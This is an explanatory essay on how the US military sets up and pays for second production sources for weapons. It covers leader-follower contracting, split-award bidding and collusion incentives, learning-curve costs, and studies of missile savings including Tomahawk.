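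In leader-follower contracting, the government addresses missing know-how by paying the developer, called the leader, to teach another company, the follower, to make the same item. It can give the leader a separate contract for this help, or have the leader take on the follower as a subcontractor until the follower is ready to sell directly to the government.

The best-known success is the ACES II ejection seat. In the 1970s the Air Force wanted one standard seat for the A-10, F-15 and F-16, which meant a large order over many years. It also wanted continuing competition, but buying two different seats would have defeated the purpose of a standard, so it chose one design and qualified a second company to build identical seats. Officials based this choice on a subjective judgment that competition would save a substantial amount of money.

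By 1979 the program's supporters claimed that the savings had more than covered the cost of qualifying the follower, the government's tests, and the follower's higher early spending on tooling and learning, but it was too soon to judge the whole production run. In 1981 the Air Force bought 381 ejection seats from two suppliers at an average of $73,781 each, about $28 million in all. GAO does not name the model, but it was very likely the ACES II. The program shows that a follower can learn to build a safety-critical product, but it is much weaker evidence that adding a follower saves money.

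The problem with this method is that the leader is training a competitor. Suppose a leader expects four more yearly orders of 250 units and earns $20,000 on each unit. As the sole source, it would make $5 million a year. With a qualified follower, it might keep 150 units a year and earn only $12,000 on each, or $1.8 million. Each year that the follower fails to qualify is therefore worth $3.2 million to the leader. Even if the government pays it $2 million to teach, the leader can collect that fee and still gain more by teaching slowly. It might assign its less experienced engineers to the job or answer only the exact questions the follower asks, which would be less blatant than withholding drawings.

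When a transfer to a second source fails, the government may find it hard to tell who is at fault. When the Navy brought in Hughes as a second source for Raytheon's SLQ-32, a system that protects ships by jamming enemy radar, each company accused the other of sabotaging the transfer, and the effort collapsed during the litigation. A guaranteed share of production can also give the second source less reason to find cheaper methods. During the 1980s, some firms concluded that they would do better if they were not the original developer, which took on most of the risk and cost of development.

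For these reasons, a group of procurement researchers recommended in 2023 that the government delete leader-follower contracting from the FAR. They argued that the method goes against the companies' basic interests and that failures were common. Their account of the incentives is convincing, but nobody seems to have compared the failure rate of leader-follower programs with that of programs using other methods. Building from drawings also produced expensive failures, as the Army found with Olin.

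Leader-follower is arguably worth keeping as a last resort, because some products depend on skills that only the original maker has, and without it there may be no second source at all. The government could also improve the incentives by paying most of the fee only when the follower passes qualification, or by guaranteeing the leader a minimum share of later orders. Followers' prices may not stay high. GAO found that the newer supplier had the lower price on half of the dual-sourced items in 1981, although it did not separate leader-follower programs from the rest.

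The 2025 rewrite did not follow the advice. According to a memo from GSA, the agency that handles much of the government's civilian purchasing, the new text keeps a description of the technique, while the detailed procedures should move to a companion guide. The subpart now has a single section, headed "Policy" (Schwabe, *Part 17*, 2025). The rewrite was supposed to keep only what was required by statute or essential to sound purchasing, so the drafters may still have seen a use for the method.

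### Teams that later compete

A company needs less teaching from its rival if it has worked on the design from the start. Burnett and Kovacic write in *Reform of United States Weapons Acquisition Policy* that in several major programs of the 1980s, companies formed teams to compete for the design contract. After the Pentagon chose a design, the members of the winning team might have to compete with each other to produce it.

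Having two companies design a weapon as a team avoids having to teach a complete newcomer, but each partner usually designs only part of the weapon. Before either can build all of it, they have to exchange their work, and a partner that expects to compete later has the same reason to hold back its best methods as a lead company teaching a newcomer. Teaming also reduces the number of competing designs, since four companies could offer four designs separately but only two if they work in pairs.

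The Navy's Trident missile shows how evenly matched companies can be after both have worked on development. In 1981 four companies were making seven Trident components, with two suppliers for each component. All four had worked on the earlier development, though GAO does not describe them as formal teams. After five years of production, the competing suppliers' total contract prices differed by an average of 1.25 percent. Strong competition would produce prices this close, but so might suppliers knowing each other's costs.

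In 1989, during a federal investigation of corruption in weapons buying, Burnett and Kovacic noted preliminary accounts that contractors may have responded to the new competition rules by rigging bids and dividing up contracts. These accounts were not about teams in particular, but a team gives its members a legitimate reason to discuss costs and production plans, and that information would help them collude on later bids.

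### Competition among subcontractors

The government can set up a second source for one part rather than for a whole weapon. It can have the prime contractor qualify two subcontractors for the part, and pay for this through the prime contract. The method suits interchangeable parts that the military needs in large numbers, such as ammunition.

In 1973 the Air Force was developing an armor-piercing round for the GAU-8/A, the cannon on the A-10 attack aircraft. The Air Force required General Electric to take on two competing subcontractors for the ammunition. Each subcontractor lined up two suppliers for the cartridge case, the propellant and the penetrator, the hard core that pierces the armor. The estimated development cost rose from $9.2 million to $15 million. The arrangement lasted through fiscal year 1977. The Air Force then began buying directly from Aerojet and Honeywell under competitive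 contracts.

A round reportedly cost 80 percent less than originally estimated. Competition can't be credited with the whole drop, because the comparison is with an early forecast and not with what a single supplier would have charged. Larger orders and improvements to the round could also have lowered the cost. But a much smaller saving would have covered the expense of adding a second subcontractor. In 1981 the Air Force bought more than 7 million 30-millimeter aircraft shells at about $13 each, almost certainly for this gun. Even if the second subcontractor caused the entire $5.8 million increase in development cost, that is about 80 cents a shell on one year's order. Ignoring inflation, a price reduction of roughly 6 percent in that year alone would have covered it.

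The ammunition program avoided several of the usual problems. Both subcontractors worked on the round during its development, so neither had to learn a finished product from a reluctant rival. General Electric did not have to train a competitor for its own business. The Air Force could also count on buying millions of rounds, while missile guidance systems are rarely bought in such numbers.

Prime contractors have less reason to dual-source their subcontracts if the government does not require it, and six of the nine military buying offices that GAO visited did not ask them to. More recently, companies have become more willing than the government to pay for a second supplier, but usually only after an existing one has fallen behind and a shortage has begun. They may draw on limited overhead funds or persuade the new supplier to buy its own tooling. They must then wait for the new supplier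 to be qualified while deliveries are already late. In its report for fiscal year 2020, the Pentagon's industrial policy office classed 98 percent of the second- and third-tier suppliers for munitions as single or sole sources.

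## What splitting an order costs, and how competition can repay it

Once two companies can build the same weapon, the government has to divide its orders between them. Each company then builds fewer units and gains less of the experience that lowers production costs. A second producer saves money only if competition lowers prices by enough to cover both this loss and the cost of setting it up.

### The arithmetic of the learning curve

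The slope of a learning curve is the percentage of unit cost that remains after each doubling of output. On an 85 percent slope, if the tenth missile costs $100,000, the 20th costs $85,000 and the 40th costs $72,250. In general, the nth unit costs

a·n^(−b), where b = −log₂(s).

Here a is the cost of the first unit and s is the slope as a decimal, so an 85 percent slope gives a b of about 0.234. The first N units together cost approximately

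a·N^(1−b) / (1−b).

If two companies each start from the first unit and build half the run, their combined production cost is about 2^b, or 1/s, times what one company would have spent, whatever the size of the order.

Suppose an order is for 4,000 missiles, the first missile costs $1 million and the slope is 85 percent. One company could build them all for about $747 million, and its last missile would cost about $143,000. Two companies building 2,000 each would spend about $879 million, or 17.6 percent more, because each company's unit cost would fall only to about $168,000. Competition would have to cut the two companies' prices by 15 percent to bring the total back to $747 million. If setting up the second company costs another 2 percent of the sole-source production cost, about $15 million, the necessary cut rises to about 16.7 percent.

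| Slope | Extra production cost of an even split | Price cut needed to break even | Price cut needed if set-up costs 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 20% | 21.6% |
| 85% | 17.6% | 15% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 10% | 11.8% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 5% | 6.9% |

A set-up cost of 2 percent is realistic, though programs vary widely. In the collection edited by Boger and Nussbaum, the Navy cost analysts Brian Flynn and Dennis Herrin put the government's start-up costs at 2.4 percent of projected sole-source cost across twelve Navy programs. The figure was 0.2 percent for a landing craft and 10.1 percent for the Phoenix missile.

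The slope usually matters more. *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions* (Harrison, 2012) treats 80 to 90 percent as the reasonable range and notes that automation flattens the learning curve, because machines mostly do not improve with practice as people do. A highly automated product with a 95 percent slope would be a much better candidate for two producers than one that skilled workers assemble by hand.

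Giving one company most of the work reduces the extra cost less than one might expect. In the missile example, an 80/20 split still costs about 13.5 percent more than a single producer, because the smaller company builds too few missiles to get far down the learning curve. Bringing in the second company late raises costs by a larger percentage. If the original company has already built 1,000 missiles and the two then share the other 3,000 equally, those 3,000 cost about 26 percent more than if the original company had built them all. Prices would have to fall by about 21 percent to offset that.

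The formula ignores the production rate and discounting, and both omissions make a second source look cheaper than it is. A factory that builds fewer units each year must spread its fixed costs over fewer units, and the government pays for the second factory years before it sees any savings. The formula also ignores knowledge transfer, which can make a second source look more expensive than it is, because a company that has learned from the original maker may build its first unit for much less than the original maker did. The 17.6 percent is therefore a benchmark, and the true figure for a given program could be well above or below it.

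### Where a lower price can come from

The simplest source of savings is profit. If a sole source earns 10 percent on top of its costs, removing all its profit lowers the price by only about 9 percent, too little to pay for an even split on an 85 percent slope. Karen Tyson of the Institute for Defense Analyses, another contributor to Boger and Nussbaum's collection, reported that several studies had found similar engineering and manufacturing hours in competitive and sole-source programs. She concluded that savings seemed to come out of profits and that the government should look for them where profits had been high. A company may also bid below cost for a while, but it will want to recover the loss later or on another contract.

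Competition may also push companies to find cheaper ways of building. *A Review of the Literature* describes a 1982 study in which Kratz and Cox proposed that competition causes a "shift and rotation" of the learning curve, in which the price drops at once and then falls faster with each doubling of cumulative output. They fitted this pattern to five missile programs. Even a small rotation saves a lot over a long production run. In the example of 4,000 missiles, the savings would cover the entire learning loss if competition from the start moved both companies from an 85 percent slope to about 83.5 percent.

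That makes forecasts easy to bias, because an analyst can turn a loss into a saving by assuming a difference of a point or two that nobody could have measured in advance. Flynn and Herrin doubted that rotating the curve was the right way to explain prices under competition. They thought a company's bid depended crucially on what it expected the other company to bid.

Sometimes the threat of a rival is enough to lower the price. The Navy considered a second source for HARM, a missile that homes in on enemy radar, and three potential competitors invested in their own ways of making it. Texas Instruments, the existing maker, cut its price by $1.2 billion for fiscal years 1983 to 1989 to remain the sole source, according to a study that Tyson cites. The size of that cut depends on what the company would have charged otherwise, which nobody can observe. A threat of this kind avoids the learning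 loss because the order isn't split. However, it works only while other companies are plausibly able to enter, and it doesn't improve continuity of supply.

How hard companies compete also depends on how much they need the work. *Competition in Defense Acquisition* (Boger, Greer and Liao, 1989) gives the example of a contract that might cost anywhere from $50,000 to $150,000 to perform. A company with idle capacity may accept an even chance of covering its costs, so it starts from about $98,000, adds a 10 percent profit and bids $107,800. A busy company may want a 75 percent chance, so it starts from $110,000 and bids $121,000. Price competition is therefore likely to be weakest during a military buildup, when companies are busy and the government has the strongest reason to want a second factory.

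### Bidding for a share of the year's order

In a typical split buy, each company submits prices every year for different shares of the order, for example one price for 20 percent, another for 30 percent, and so on up to 80 percent. Officials combine offers that add up to the full order and compare the total prices.

The loser's guaranteed share can make losing attractive. In an invented example, the government orders 1,000 missiles a year, which cost either of two companies $200,000 each to build. It pays each company its own bid but will not accept more than $230,000. Under a 60/40 split, a company that bids $230,000 and loses still sells 400 missiles and earns $12 million. If it wins with a bid of $210,000, it sells 600 and earns only $6 million. The companies will undercut each other only until the winning bid falls to $220,000, where winning also earns $12 million, because winning with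 a lower bid would earn less than losing.

| Split | Profit from losing at the highest price | Lowest margin at which winning pays as well |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | $15 million | $30,000 |
| 60/40 | $12 million | $20,000 |
| 80/20 | $6 million | $7,500 |
| Winner takes all | $0 | $0 |

Harrison gets the same result for an even split in a more detailed model. A company that will receive half the order at any price has no reason to bid below the maximum. A smaller guaranteed share leads companies to bid lower, but it also leaves the loser with less experience for the following year.

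Boger and colleagues call the company with the minority share a "happy loser". The government may find its price hard to challenge because officials lose much of their authority to check a contractor's cost data under competitive bidding. Boger and colleagues plotted two years of bids from one contractor on an unnamed weapon. At 20 percent of the order, its prices were far higher than expected from its past costs. Its unit price also rose at 70 and 80 percent of the order, where larger volume should have lowered it, and its bids were higher in the second year than in the first, even after adjusting for inflation. They took all three patterns as signs of gaming. The rise at 70 and 80 percent could have an innocent explanation, such as overtime or extra tooling in a factory short of capacity, but that would not explain the high price for the smallest share.

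Complete sets of bids from both companies rarely become public. Anton, Brusco and Lopomo (2009) obtained one for three yearly orders of an American missile, which they analyze in *Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies*. Procurement officials had already told them of suspicions that the bidders were gaming the process. The missile's developer was bidding against a company that had received the developer's technology. The amounts below are in millions of 2005 dollars. The first order was about three-quarters the size of each of the other two.

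| Year | Developer's share | Price of the split the government chose | Lowest offer to supply everything | Premium for the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.3% | 500.0 | 403.9 | 96.1 (24%) |
| 2 | 66% | 547.6 | 480.3 | 67.2 (14%) |
| 3 | 42.9% | 428.0 | 381.5 | 46.4 (12%) |

In the first year, the second company charged $144 million for 13.7 percent of the missiles. Based on its bids, the developer would have added those missiles to its share for $48 million, so buying them from the second company was a very bad deal judged on that year alone.

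But the second company had little experience when the bidding began, having built only about 15 percent as many missiles as the developer. By the third year it made the lower offer for the whole order, and the government's premium had helped to pay for that competition. The premiums also don't show that the program would have been cheaper without a second source, because the developer made its low offers for the whole order while it had a rival. If the government had accepted the first of those offers, the rival might have closed its line, and the developer could then have raised its price.

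### How two bidders can avoid competing

In the third year, the total price was almost the same for every split the government could have chosen, with a difference of less than $2 million between the cheapest and the most expensive. Bidders can produce such a pattern without any secret agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it differs from the bid rigging that federal investigators were looking into in the late 1980s.

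The price of a split is the sum of two bids, so either company can veto a split by asking a very high price for its part, as Anton and Yao (1992) point out in *Coordination in split award auctions*. A split therefore happens only if both companies want it, and in their model both ask a price for it that does not vary with their actual costs.

An invented example shows why neither company underbids the other. Each can build the whole order for $100 million or half of it for $45 million, perhaps because the whole order would require overtime. Each asks $55 million for half and $110 million for everything. The government splits the order and pays $110 million, and each company earns $10 million. To win the whole order, a company would have to bid slightly less than $110 million and would earn slightly less than $10 million, so it has no reason to try. Splitting the order reduces the production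 cost from $100 million to $90 million, but the companies keep that saving and another $10 million. Anton and Yao (1989), in *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation*, found this combination of efficient production and collusive prices in a model where the suppliers know each other's costs.

The result depends on a split order being cheaper to produce than a whole one. On an 85 percent learning curve with no other effects, half of a $100 million order costs about $59 million, so two halves cost about $118 million. In that case, a company can profitably undercut any split by offering to build the whole order, and the companies can no longer coordinate on a split.

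Tacit collusion can return if the government is known to want two suppliers. Anton and colleagues show that each company can then add the full value of that preference to its price for half the order. If the government would pay $30 million extra for a split, each can ask as much as $71 million for half, and the government pays $142 million. To undercut that, one company would have to offer the whole order for less than $112 million, which would earn it no more than the $12 million it makes from the split. The government therefore pays $42 million more than the cost of using one producer, to get a benefit it values at $30 million. This fits the missile bids, because both companies learned from the first award that the government would pay a large premium to keep two suppliers. But this is only one program, and the price of the chosen split still fell by 22 percent between the second and third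 years for the same number of missiles, though tacit collusion may have slowed the fall.

A government can also gain from allowing splits. This is most likely when it does not know the companies' costs and there is a good chance that both would find the whole order expensive to build. In one numerical example, Anton and colleagues calculate that the buyer pays about 5 percent less on average than in a winner-take-all auction. But in the auction that allows splits, the companies can also settle on a higher price for the split, and the buyer then pays more.

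To rule those out, the government can announce a maximum price for a split and give the whole order to one company if the bids for a split exceed it. This threat is more credible than one in a winner-take-all contest, where the government would have to go without the weapon if both bids were too high. Changing the form of the auction seems less useful. *Split-Award Auctions*, which studies auctions where the buyer announces the shares beforehand, finds that sealed bids and open, descending bids lead to the same expected cost.

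### Competing again the next year

Splitting an order also changes the next contest, because this year's winner gains more experience. Harrison modeled this for 100 units on an 85 percent slope, with two companies that each develop their own version. Over three successive orders split 80/20, the companies really compete only for the first. The loser then falls so far behind on cost that it cannot profitably win again, so it asks the maximum price for its guaranteed share. The winner knows this and raises its price too.

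Harrison's remedy is to make the last order winner-take-all and put most of the units in it. If the small early orders are split 60/40, the best outcome for the government costs slightly less than the most expensive sole-source outcome. With 1,000 units instead of 100, the best outcome costs 7 percent less. This may be a sensible way to buy cheaply, but it leaves the government with one supplier at the end, so it does not suit a program meant to keep a second source for wartime capacity or continuity.

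Harrison's results are pessimistic partly because of his assumptions. A sole source in his model can never earn more than 10 percent profit, and in the cases he reports, competition does not make either company learn faster. Savings can therefore come only from lower profit margins, and they must cover a second development contract and a learning loss of about 17 percent. Levenson (2014) also concluded in *DoD Acquisition–To Compete or Not Compete* that competition may raise the Pentagon's costs, but he built on Harrison's framework, so his result does not independently confirm Harrison's.

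Dual sourcing does better when the alternative is a winner that nobody can challenge later. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* (Klotz and Chatterjee, 1995) studies two successive orders where producers learn from experience and new bidders must pay to enter, and finds that dual sourcing sometimes lowers the total expected cost of both orders. The case for it is often stronger when the buyer cannot commit to a long-term contract or when suppliers cannot bid away the gains they expect later, and both conditions are common in defense. If companies bid very low for the first order in the hope of a monopoly on the second, the government collects much of that monopoly profit in advance. A company that is short of cash, or that doubts Congress will fund the second order, will not bid so low.

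More often, the second source appears after the developer has already begun production. Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second sourcing and the experience curve*, model this as a first contract with the developer followed by an auction for the remaining units. They look for the first contract that minimizes the government's total cost when the developer knows more about its own costs than the government does. In their model, the government has to consider the price of the early units and the later auction together. A program office that negotiates the first contract without thinking about the auction may therefore pay too much.

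A second source can also weaken the incentive to develop a good weapon. The economists Michael Riordan and David Sappington argued this in 1989, with reasoning close to Rogerson's view of production profits as a prize. The effect matters most when companies put their own money and best engineers into development in the hope of profiting from production, and least when the government can pay for good development work directly.

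Anton and Yao's 1989 paper qualifies this argument. The high profits two suppliers can earn from a split order may encourage companies to invest beforehand, so a buyer might prefer a split even though it pays more for production. A government should not count on the same arrangement to both lower prices and strengthen incentives to develop, because competition is supposed to remove the profit that would reward the developers.

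## What studies of dual-sourced weapons found

Researchers have tried since the 1960s to measure whether competition saved money, and their results range from a saving of 68 percent to a loss of 71 percent. To calculate a saving, they need the price a sole source would have charged. Nobody can observe that price once a second company is making the weapon, so every study has to estimate it.

### The 25 percent figure

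According to Boger and colleagues, Robert McNamara based his 25 percent figure on evidence from GAO. He presented it in April 1965 at hearings published as the Joint Economic Committee's *Economic Impact of Federal Procurement* (1965). The figure described repeat purchases of existing items, not what the government would save by paying for a second missile factory.

A fall in price between two orders can also overstate the effect of competition, because production experience might have lowered the price anyway. If GAO compared old prices with new ones without adjusting for this, a doubling of output on an 85 percent learning curve could account for 15 of the 25 percentage points.

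Later writers counted McNamara's statement as a study. *Competition in Defense Acquisitions* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Arendt, 2009), a University of Maryland report, reproduces a Pentagon advisory board's list of 13 studies from 1964 to 1979, one of which is McNamara's testimony. Two other entries, from 1964 and 1968, also report exactly 25 percent, and none of the three gives the number of systems examined. The figures may match partly because some of these entries repeat others.

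### The studies of the 1970s

William Washington's *A Review of the Literature* covers five later, better-documented studies: Olson and colleagues (1974), Zusman and Asher (1974), Lovett and Norton (1978), Daly and colleagues (1979), and Drinnon and Hiller (1979). The table gives their results as Washington reports them, except that the number of systems Zusman and Asher studied comes from the advisory board's list.

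| Study | What it examined | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | Aircraft spare parts | 10 to 17%, most likely 12% |
| Zusman and Asher | 20 systems | 37% on average |
| Lovett and Norton | 11 contracts that had been sole-source | 0 to 34% |
| Daly and colleagues | 31 programs, including five missiles, a bomb and electronic parts | 35% on average |
| Drinnon and Hiller | 45 programs, mostly subassemblies and small electronics | From a 16% loss to a 68% saving, median about 39% |

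Olson and colleagues considered the cost of holding a competition but thought it negligible for spare parts. The other four studies left out both this cost and the cost of setting up the new company. The advisory board nevertheless listed all four under the heading "observed net savings".

Leaving out these costs matters less when the saving is large, since set-up costs near the Navy's average of 2.4 percent would still leave most of a 35 percent saving. A bigger problem is that most of the items were small. In 1982 an analyst named Trainor reviewed 55 items from two of these studies and found that 48 were not major systems and typically cost a few thousand dollars each. The only major weapons were a ship, a missile and a small helicopter.

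Savings on larger items were lower. Drinnon and Hiller found savings of 10 to 18 percent on major systems. Daly and colleagues guessed that a winner-take-all contest would save about 20 percent and a split award only about 10 percent, so an average that mixes the two is a poor measure of what dual sourcing saves. For Navy weapons bought in the 1980s, Flynn and Herrin found savings of 14 percent before subtracting some of the costs of competition. They warned that the result might not hold once orders shrank.

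In 1984, GAO tried to determine whether dual sourcing had saved or lost the government money, but could not because it had a cost study for only one of the 27 dual-sourced items it confirmed. Those items accounted for about $2 billion of contracts in fiscal year 1981, roughly 5 percent of the spending GAO examined. The buying offices saw no need to compare costs when they wanted a second source for wartime production. GAO advised the Pentagon to use its new authority cautiously and document the savings case by case.

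### The same weapons, different answers

Researchers also disagreed about individual weapons. Washington compared the results of six studies that had examined some of the same programs, with losses shown as negative numbers.

| Weapon | Studies | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOW anti-tank missile | 6 | 9% | 48% |
| Bullpup air-to-ground missile | 5 | 14% | 46% |
| Shillelagh tank-fired missile | 5 | −8% | 9% |
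| Sidewinder 9B air-to-air missile | 3 | −6% | 17% |
| Sparrow 7F air-to-air missile | 2 | −25% | 14% |
| Sidewinder 9D/G air-to-air missile | 3 | −71% | 1% |

The studies defined savings differently and counted different costs. For the Shillelagh missile alone, another analyst showed that the result could range from a 14 percent loss to a 22 percent saving, depending on the data, the statistical method and the definition of savings.

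Boger and colleagues thought that timing explained much of the variation in savings between programs. For seven programs with verifiable data, they looked up how much of its capacity the aerospace industry was using while each program had two producers. The figure was 64 to 76 percent for the three programs that saved money (TOW, Bullpup and the Rockeye bomb) and 82 to 92 percent for the four that lost money, mostly during the Vietnam War. This fits the theory that companies with idle factories bid lower.

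If capacity had no effect, the three gains would fall in the three periods with the lowest capacity use only one time in 35. But seven programs is a small sample, and the researchers may have considered other explanations before choosing this one. They also used an industry-wide rate, which may not match that of the two companies bidding. Estimates of the savings differ, but the pattern still holds if the Sparrow's 14 percent gain is correct, because the Sparrow had the lowest capacity use of the four programs counted as losses.

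### Four accounts of missile savings

*A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (Falk 1990), a Virginia Tech paper, found losses where most earlier studies had found gains. The economist Thomas Lyon then wrote two papers that used statistics to compare missiles over many years. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (Lyon 2000) separated simple missiles from complex ones, and *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?* (Lyon 2006) also examined why the military chose certain programs for a second source. Gansler and colleagues relied on the 2006 paper for the claim that dual sourcing saved 20 percent across 14 programs.

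| Work | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falk | Four missile programs with past competition | Contractors' prices, allowing for production rate | A loss on all four |
| Lyon, 2000 | 14 missile systems, averaging 12.5 years of production | Effect of dual sourcing on unit cost, for simple and complex missiles | No apparent saving on simple missiles; lower unit cost for the average complex missile by the seventh year |
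| Lyon, 2006 | Tactical missiles over several years | Effect of dual sourcing on cost, corrected for how programs were chosen | A significant reduction |
| Gansler and colleagues | 14 tactical missile programs, 1975 to 1995 | Cost after allowing for two producers and smaller quantities | A net saving of about 20% |

In 2000 Lyon classed missiles as simple or complex by their guidance and control systems. For complex missiles, a second source made costs fall faster with experience but sacrificed some economies of scale, so the savings took years to appear. He found no benefit for simple missiles, although Pentagon policy had encouraged competition particularly for simpler technologies. He had theoretical grounds to expect second sourcing to work better for complex missiles, because two companies can collude more easily when they know each other's costs, which is less likely when the technology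 is new and difficult.

The seven-year wait could explain part of the conflict with Falk. A study of only the first few years of competition would count the losses but not the later savings. Falk's result also depended on how strongly a contractor's costs responded to larger output. If unit cost falls steeply when a factory runs faster, splitting the order costs more, and the same prices can look like a loss instead of a gain.

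Lyon's 2006 paper examines another source of error, which is how the military chose programs for dual sourcing. If it brought in second sources mainly for troubled missiles, those missiles might cost more than others even after competition lowered their prices, and a simple comparison would make dual sourcing look worse than it is. Lyon found that the military used a second source more often after the first company had quality problems, but not after it failed to cut costs. The military also chose programs where tacit collusion was likely to be difficult, so significant savings in those programs may not carry over to programs where collusion is easier.

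The evidence for a 20 percent saving is weaker than the figure's frequent use suggests. Gansler and colleagues attribute it to Lyon's 2006 paper, but Lyon's own summary of that paper gives no percentage. They also describe the 20 percent as net of added costs, while Lyon's summary of his 2000 paper leaves open whether the savings on complex missiles would cover the cost of transferring the technology. An opinion article in Breaking Defense goes further and credits second sourcing with "cost savings in at least 14 tactical missile programs", although Lyon found no apparent saving on the simple missiles among his 14. Lyon's two papers and the Maryland report shouldn't count as three independent findings.

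Researchers also classify programs differently. Johnstone (2022), citing Lyon, lists the Maverick, Phoenix and Stinger missiles as dual-sourced, while a 1990 study by the research organization RAND used early versions of all three as examples of single-source production. Both classifications can be right, because a missile may have one maker for its first version and two for a later one.

### Other signs that competition lowers prices

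Gansler and colleagues also found that in seven missile programs, the second company's price fell faster than the first company's, by 2 to 9 percentage points for each doubling of output. Because this compares the two companies with each other, it cannot show that buying from both cost less than buying from one. The second company's price may also have fallen faster only because it started higher.

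*The effects of competition on defense contractor pricing behavior* (1988) comes closer to the right comparison. It examined five subsystems of the AIM-9M Sidewinder missile and found that the first company made larger price cuts after a second arrived, and that the second company's prices were competitive immediately. This is good evidence that a rival changes a company's pricing, but whether the buyer saves money overall also depends on the cost of setting up the rival.

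The Maryland report also cites a 2001 Pentagon analysis in which costs grew during production by 4 percent for six dual-source programs and 15 percent for 19 others. During development, they grew by 7 percent and 29 percent, respectively. Because a second producer normally arrives only after development, the dual-source programs may have been easier or better managed from the start, or their developers may have controlled costs sooner because they expected a rival. One of the six was the HARM missile, which other studies treat as single-source.

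Savings on electronics look more reliable. In 2001 RAND researchers examined ten electronics programs with two or more production sources and found that all ten had saved money, five of them more than 30 percent. They estimated that a second production line for the whole F-35 fighter would cost $1 billion to $4 billion, and that competition would not save enough to cover that cost. They suggested keeping competition for its electronics instead.

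### How Tomahawk got a second producer

The Tomahawk cruise missile is the best-documented success. *Dual-Source Procurement in the Tomahawk Program*, a 1990 RAND study by Birkler and Large, followed it through five years of competition. General Dynamics had developed the airframe and assembled the missile, and McDonnell Douglas had developed the guidance system. The program office wanted one company to guarantee the complete missile, but General Dynamics would not guarantee the guidance system.

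In August 1981 the office began negotiating an exchange in which each company would learn to build the other's part. Talks moved slowly at first. Neither company owned proprietary rights to important parts of its work, and once the office established that it could therefore bring in a third company, both agreed to the exchange.

The Navy refused to pay the start-up costs, so the companies bought the tooling and test equipment themselves and recovered the money gradually through the price of their missiles. General Dynamics estimated the extra one-time cost of having two producers at $55 million. Birkler and Large estimated the cost of entry at less than 2 percent of the projected cost of producing more than 4,000 missiles.

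The office guaranteed each company 30 percent of every yearly order, or 40 percent in the first two years if the exchange stayed on schedule. The exchange fell behind, and neither company was ready to compete in fiscal year 1984. The office therefore gave each a practice order for 36 units of the part it was learning to make, and competition began a year late.

The office wanted second sources for major components too. Williams International, a small firm that made the engine, was reluctant to license a rival. It agreed after the office and the Air Force threatened to start a new engine program, and it received a 12 percent fee on each engine the second company made. Litton, which made the navigation unit, would license its gyroscopes and accelerometers only to another Litton division. The office accepted Litton's Canadian company as the second source. This gave the office a second factory,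 but both bidders had the same parent. Litton could, however, point to past cases in which one of its divisions had underbid another.

The table shows how many complete missiles each company won and the average price in millions of 1985 dollars.

| Fiscal year | General Dynamics | McDonnell Douglas | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 180 | 120 | 1.041 |
| 1986 | 206 | 139 | 0.957 |
| 1987 | 160 | 240 | 0.696 |
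| 1988 | 332 | 143 | 0.586 |
| 1989 | 99 | 231 | 0.563 |

Birkler and Large thought that serious competition began only in 1987, when McDonnell Douglas bid about 15 percent less than General Dynamics and won 60 percent of the order. General Dynamics then cut its airframe bid by 35 percent and won 70 percent. The next year McDonnell Douglas cut its missile price by about 40 percent and took back the larger share. (The RAND text puts that share at 65 percent, but the quantities make it 70.)

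The average price fell by 46 percent over these five years. It had already fallen by 51 percent between 1981 and 1984, as production grew from a very low level and before the companies competed for complete missiles. The later fall alone therefore doesn't show how much competition saved.

### Why nobody knows what Tomahawk saved

In 1982 the program office predicted that a second source would save more than $500 million over 4,500 missiles. It later forecast that the second source would pay for itself after 500 to 600 missiles, but this took about 1,400. Estimates of the total saving still rose, because prices dropped sharply after 1986.

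| Estimate | Expected total saving, without adjusting for inflation |
|---|---|
| Program office, 1987 | $1.2 billion |
| General Dynamics, 1988 | $433 million |
| Navy cost analysts, 1989 | $630 million |
| RAND, using program office data from 1989 | $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion |

Discounting, which gives less weight to later savings, reduced the Navy analysts' estimated saving to $270 million in 1989 dollars. Estimates differed even for the years through 1987, when forecasts of future prices mattered much less. Three studies put the saving for those years at $18 million, $46 million and $176 million.

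The largest source of disagreement is the estimate of what a sole supplier would have charged. Analysts usually fit a learning curve to the prices paid before competition and extend it over the rest of the program. The program office used only the first two yearly orders, because the coming competition might already have lowered prices in the next two. It got a slope of 87.1 percent, which implied that one producer would have charged $4.9 billion for 4,591 missiles. Using all four orders would have given a slope of 86.1 percent and reduced the estimated saving by about $500 million.

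Using slopes from other missiles changes the estimate just as much. Birkler and Large looked at six single-source programs and found that slopes were usually 85 percent or steeper. If the first Tomahawk cost what the program office calculated but the slope was 85 percent, one producer would have charged about $3.8 billion, $1.1 billion less than the office assumed. That difference is enough to remove most of the saving the office claimed in 1987. General Dynamics had projected a slope of 91.6 percent for itself, and almost any competitor would seem to save money compared with such a flat curve.

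Boeing had no rival producer for its air-launched cruise missile, yet its 1,600th missile cost 15 percent as much as its first, compared with 23 percent for the dual-sourced Tomahawk. But Boeing had won the contracts for its first 625 missiles in competition, so it was not a typical sole source. A McDonnell Douglas executive also objected that Tomahawk was harder to build cheaply because it was more complex and came in several versions.

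Birkler and Large concluded that substantial savings were indisputable but that nobody could put a dollar value on them without guessing the sole-source price. The sequence of bids is better evidence of those savings than any fitted curve. Each company cut its price deeply after losing the larger share, and General Dynamics' 1988 bid was well below what it had projected as a sole source. The date of the study still affects the verdict. The Navy analysts calculated that the program was about $70 million behind in 1986, so anyone who ended a study then would have called it a failure.

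General Dynamics argued that the Navy could have gotten the low prices without a second producer. In 1985 it had offered to supply every missile for several years, and it claimed that accepting the offer would have saved $189 million. The program office did not dispute the arithmetic, but replied that General Dynamics had made the offer while facing a competitor, and that nothing would have kept prices falling after 1987 if that competitor had left.

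### Quality and delivery

The Tomahawk program office wanted two producers mainly to increase wartime capacity and make the missile more reliable, not to save money. Each company had to guarantee the complete missiles it built. Gansler and colleagues write that competition raised reliability from about 80 percent to 97 percent. If that is right, failures fell from one missile in five to about one in 33, which could be worth more to the Navy than any of the estimated savings.

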